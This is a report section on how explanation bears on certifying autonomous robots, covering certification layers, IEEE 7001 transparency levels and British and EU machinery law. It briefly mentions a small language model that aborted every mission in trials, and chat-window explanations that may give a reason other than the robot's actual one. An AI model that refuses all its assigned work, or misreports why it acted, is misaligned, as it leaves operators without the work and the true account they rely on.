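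Above all, the students could check the Recommender's charts against a map that showed all the relevant conditions, but an operator often has only the data the vehicle could send, and the explanation comes from the same data. When that data has gaps, an explanation helps most if it shows what is missing and what the operator could inspect to tell the possible causes apart.

A control room could also use the experimenters' procedure and have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the program's. That would make them think about the fault first, and once the workshop had opened up the vehicle, the company would know whether its operators were right to change their minds. Because this takes time, it would suit a vehicle floating safely at the surface better than one that is still sinking.

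## How does explanation bear on certifying an autonomous robot?

An operator wants to know why a robot has just done something, but a certifier has to judge before deployment whether it will behave acceptably on future missions. An explanation of a past mission helps the certifier only indirectly.

### What certifiers work from

Fisher and colleagues distinguish certification from regulations and standards. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that a recognised authority issues to make systems safe. Standards are documents, usually written by panels of experts, that give guidance on proving compliance. Certification is a legal assessment more than a scientific one. For a robot in an explosive atmosphere, the law prohibits igniting gas, a standard describes a flameproof housing, and the certifier checks the housing.

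This works because engineers can list the ways a motor might ignite gas, and the list stays the same for the motor's lifetime. Fisher and colleagues found that certifiers and regulators often assume that every hazard can be listed in this way and that the list won't change. An autonomous robot in a cluttered, changing place will encounter hazards that nobody listed, and one that keeps learning after delivery may create new ones.

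Standards also leave out a lot because they were written for people. A technician on the way to read a gauge would report a smell of gas without being told to, but a robot will report it only if somebody thought to specify it. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licence a person would need for the same job. Regulators would then add the abilities examiners take for granted, such as a pilot's sense that a vibration is wrong.

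The requirements also have to include a minimum amount of work that the system must do. In one of the paper's examples, an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding every aircraft. Similarly, the small language model that aborted every mission in Halba and colleagues' trials would have passed any test that counted only the missions it wrongly continued.

### Why the reason matters

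Two self-driving cars may break the same speed limit, one because it has stored the wrong limit and the other because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues use this contrast to argue that a certifier sometimes needs to know both what a system did and why.

Suppose a wheeled robot makes a nightly round of ten pumps on a gas platform, and an operator on shore can question it in a chat window. One night it turns back after the sixth pump. It may have measured gas ahead, in which case it worked as designed, or it may have mistaken a reflection in a puddle for an obstacle, in which case it will probably turn back whenever it rains. Its track on the map is the same either way.

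Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, with aviation as their model:

- The *reactions layer* handles low-level control, as an autopilot does. For the pump robot, this includes steering straight on a wet deck.
- The *rules layer* applies explicit instructions, like the rules of the air. One of the robot's rules might be to turn back when the gas reading passes a set limit.
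- The *principles layer* deals with situations that the rules don't cover, or in which it may be right to break them. Pilots call the equivalent skill airmanship.

The robot would need the principles layer if its battery were nearly flat and the only way back to the charger ran past the gas, because one rule would require it to return and another would forbid the route. In the paper's example, a drone that is about to crash should enter a forbidden but unpopulated area if it would otherwise come down on a populated one.

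A certifier hardly needs a reason for what the robot does in the reactions layer, because they can measure behaviour such as how fast it stops. In the rules layer, the reason is the rule that applied. In the principles layer, the reason is the priority that prevailed, and without knowing it a certifier can't tell a justified exception to a rule from a malfunction.

If developers make these reasons explicit in the software, certifiers can check them before a mission as well as read them afterwards. Fisher and colleagues recommend building the high-level decision-maker as a "rational agent", a program with explicit goals, beliefs and intentions. Verification software can then check why the program chooses an action, as well as what it does and when. For the pump robot, it could search every state of a model of the program for one in which the robot believes there is gas ahead and drives on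 anyway. If it finds none, that is evidence about future missions, but only about the robot's decisions. A robot with a dead gas sensor may still believe the air is clear and drive into the leak, because the check doesn't test whether the robot's beliefs are true.

Records of past missions can't give the same assurance, however well the robot explains them. Fisher and colleagues considered certifying a system from a model of its behaviour that software extracts from its logs. Such a model covers only what the system has already done, so the certificate would apply only to those runs. The same limit applies to a robot's answers in a chat window, however many of them are good.

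The check also needs requirements in a form that software can process, but standards are written in ordinary prose. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues judged that nobody could reliably translate whole standards into formal requirements. Language models have improved so much since then that translation may no longer be the main obstacle. Somebody still has to decide what a sentence requires of a machine when the person who wrote it was relying on human judgement.

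### A scale for transparency

Hastie wrote the paper on IEEE P7001 with 12 co-authors. P7001 was the draft standard that the engineering body IEEE published as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard grew out of an ethics initiative that IEEE launched in 2016, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The standard therefore shouldn't count as an ORCA Hub product, although it deals with much the same problem.

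Winfield and colleagues observe that different people need different information, so the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor awards a level by deciding only whether the robot demonstrably has the feature that level requires. Level 1 describes what a well-designed system of 2021 would usually have. The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice.

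In shortened form, the draft's requirements for robots in two of the groups were:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements |
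| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an existing open or industry format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot can't reach level 4 without meeting level 3, but a designer can provide one of the users' levels without the others.

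The pump robot has a manual, and when the operator asks why it turned back, the chat window shows that there was gas near the seventh pump. The robot therefore meets levels 1 and 3 for users. It would reach level 4 if the chat window could also show how the robot would respond to a gas alarm while it was between two pumps.

Suppose the seventh pump catches fire a week later. Investigators will want to know whether the robot detected gas, when it did, and whether that was why it turned back. A saved chat proves only what the operator was told. If the answer came from a tree of likely reasons, as MIRIAM's did, the robot's software may have turned it back for a different reason. Level 4 for investigators requires a record of the actual reason, and Winfield and colleagues note that this requires access to the control system, which manufacturers don't normally open to other software.

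Even a robot that logged every reason might not get past level 2, because level 3 requires the log to follow an existing standard, and in 2021 there was none for robots in general. The requirement helps investigators, who would otherwise have to learn a new format after every accident, but it means a robot's score can understate how much it records.

At the lowest level, certifiers see documents that show how the manufacturer verified the robot (checked that it works correctly) and validated it (checked that it is the right robot for the job). Higher levels may require a simulation of the robot, its source code, and everything needed to repeat the manufacturer's tests. For a robot that learns, this includes where its training data came from. The chat window supplies none of this, but a certifier could use it in a test by creating a gas reading, asking the robot why it turned back, and comparing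 the answer with the log.

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and they want a statement of the level reached for each group. How high the levels should be depends on a risk assessment. They say a hospital vacuum cleaner, for example, needs neither a "why" function nor logged reasons, because it can do only a few things. The case for both is much stronger for a robot that decides whether to drive towards a gas leak.

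### The limits of the standard

Winfield and colleagues report that the working group disagreed over whether an explanation is always better than a plain log, because an explanation is the system's own interpretation of events and can introduce errors or bias. The draft doesn't settle this question, which is a serious one for a system that explains itself through a chat window. The draft's definition of transparency requires honest information, so a false answer doesn't count as transparent. But the user levels, as the paper sets them out, include no minimum accuracy, so an assessor who sees a fluent answer to "why" could easily mark the requirement as met.

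The draft doesn't explain how to build any of the features either, and some of the higher levels depended on techniques that weren't ready in 2021. Winfield and colleagues judged "why" and "what if" functions to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, although Hastie's group had been using an expert's tree to answer "why" questions since 2018.

Transparency can also conflict with security and privacy, and explanations can make users over-confident. The standard's wording also has to be general, because it covers everything from toys to medical software. The working group hoped that others would write versions for particular fields. An offshore version could specify, for instance, which reasons a vehicle must send over a slow acoustic link and which it can store until somebody recovers the vehicle.

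### What an approved robot has been approved for

The explosion-protected robot that MarineLink described is ANYmal X, from the Swiss company ANYbotics. Deliveries began in October 2026, with the energy company Equinor among the first customers. ANYbotics designed the robot to meet ATEX and its international counterpart, IECEx. On its rounds, it checks for overheating, leaks and unusual noises, and its software sends the findings to the customer's maintenance system.

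Explosion-protection approval covers none of those judgements, so a buyer can't learn from it how often the robot misses a fault, or whether the robot could explain why it missed one. ANYbotics may well have tested those judgements thoroughly, and BP, Shell and other companies have evaluated the technology on hundreds of missions since 2023.

### British and European law

British law covers a robot's decisions in general terms. Most of the legislation that HSE enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies to AI as it does to any other technology. A company must assess the risks of any AI that affects safety at work and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. It could count a chat window as a precaution, but it would have to show that the window reduces risk, and the experiments on trust provide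 little evidence of that. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. It also plans to study how "cognitive offloading", or leaving one's thinking to a machine, affects people in major-hazard industries.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, is more specific. It applies from 20 January 2027, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms that this includes Northern Ireland. It leaves the risk of igniting an explosive atmosphere to separate legislation, but three of its other requirements concern what people can find out about an autonomous machine:

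- **Planned actions.** Where relevant, the machine must communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.
- **Supervision.** Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must give a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, and an alert when something dangerous or unforeseen requires intervention. The supervisor may only start it, stop it or move it to safety, and the machine must not run while this function is off.
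- **Records.** The machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must last for a year.

The duty to explain covers a robot's future actions, whereas the pump robot's operator is asking about something that has already happened. The duty also applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", so a robot that follows fixed rules may be exempt, even though its behaviour would be the easiest to explain. The Regulation also defines a supervisor separately from an operator, so it is somewhat unclear whether the duty extends to someone watching from shore.

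The records come closer to what an accident investigator needs, but they exist only so that a national authority can check that the machine complies. Neither the operator nor the platform's owner gains a right to see them.

Some offshore robots will fall outside these rules. The Regulation excludes seagoing vessels, mobile offshore units such as floating rigs, and the machinery installed on them. A robot on a fixed platform seems to be covered, but it is less clear whether an underwater survey vehicle would be. Such a vehicle could hardly give its supervisor a complete view over an acoustic link.

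The rules are also changing before they take effect. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Trade unionists have objected to the change. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that workers might have to wait until 2028 for safeguards against this.

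The complaint about records is fair, since the Machinery Regulation's data is for the authorities, not the driver. The complaint about delay is weaker, because the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have waited until then anyway. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains the change in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It says the existing safety requirements still apply, but that much depends on what the Commission writes.

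Even then, the new requirements may not cover a chat window. They will apply to AI that serves as a safety component, and under the 2026 law, software intended solely to assist users does not perform a safety function. A program that only explains a robot's behaviour looks like user assistance. However, a component is also safety-related under the law if its failure endangers people, and a wrong explanation could do that. If the chat window gives a puddle as the reason for the robot's behaviour when the robot has detected gas, the operator may send a technician to look at the seventh pump.
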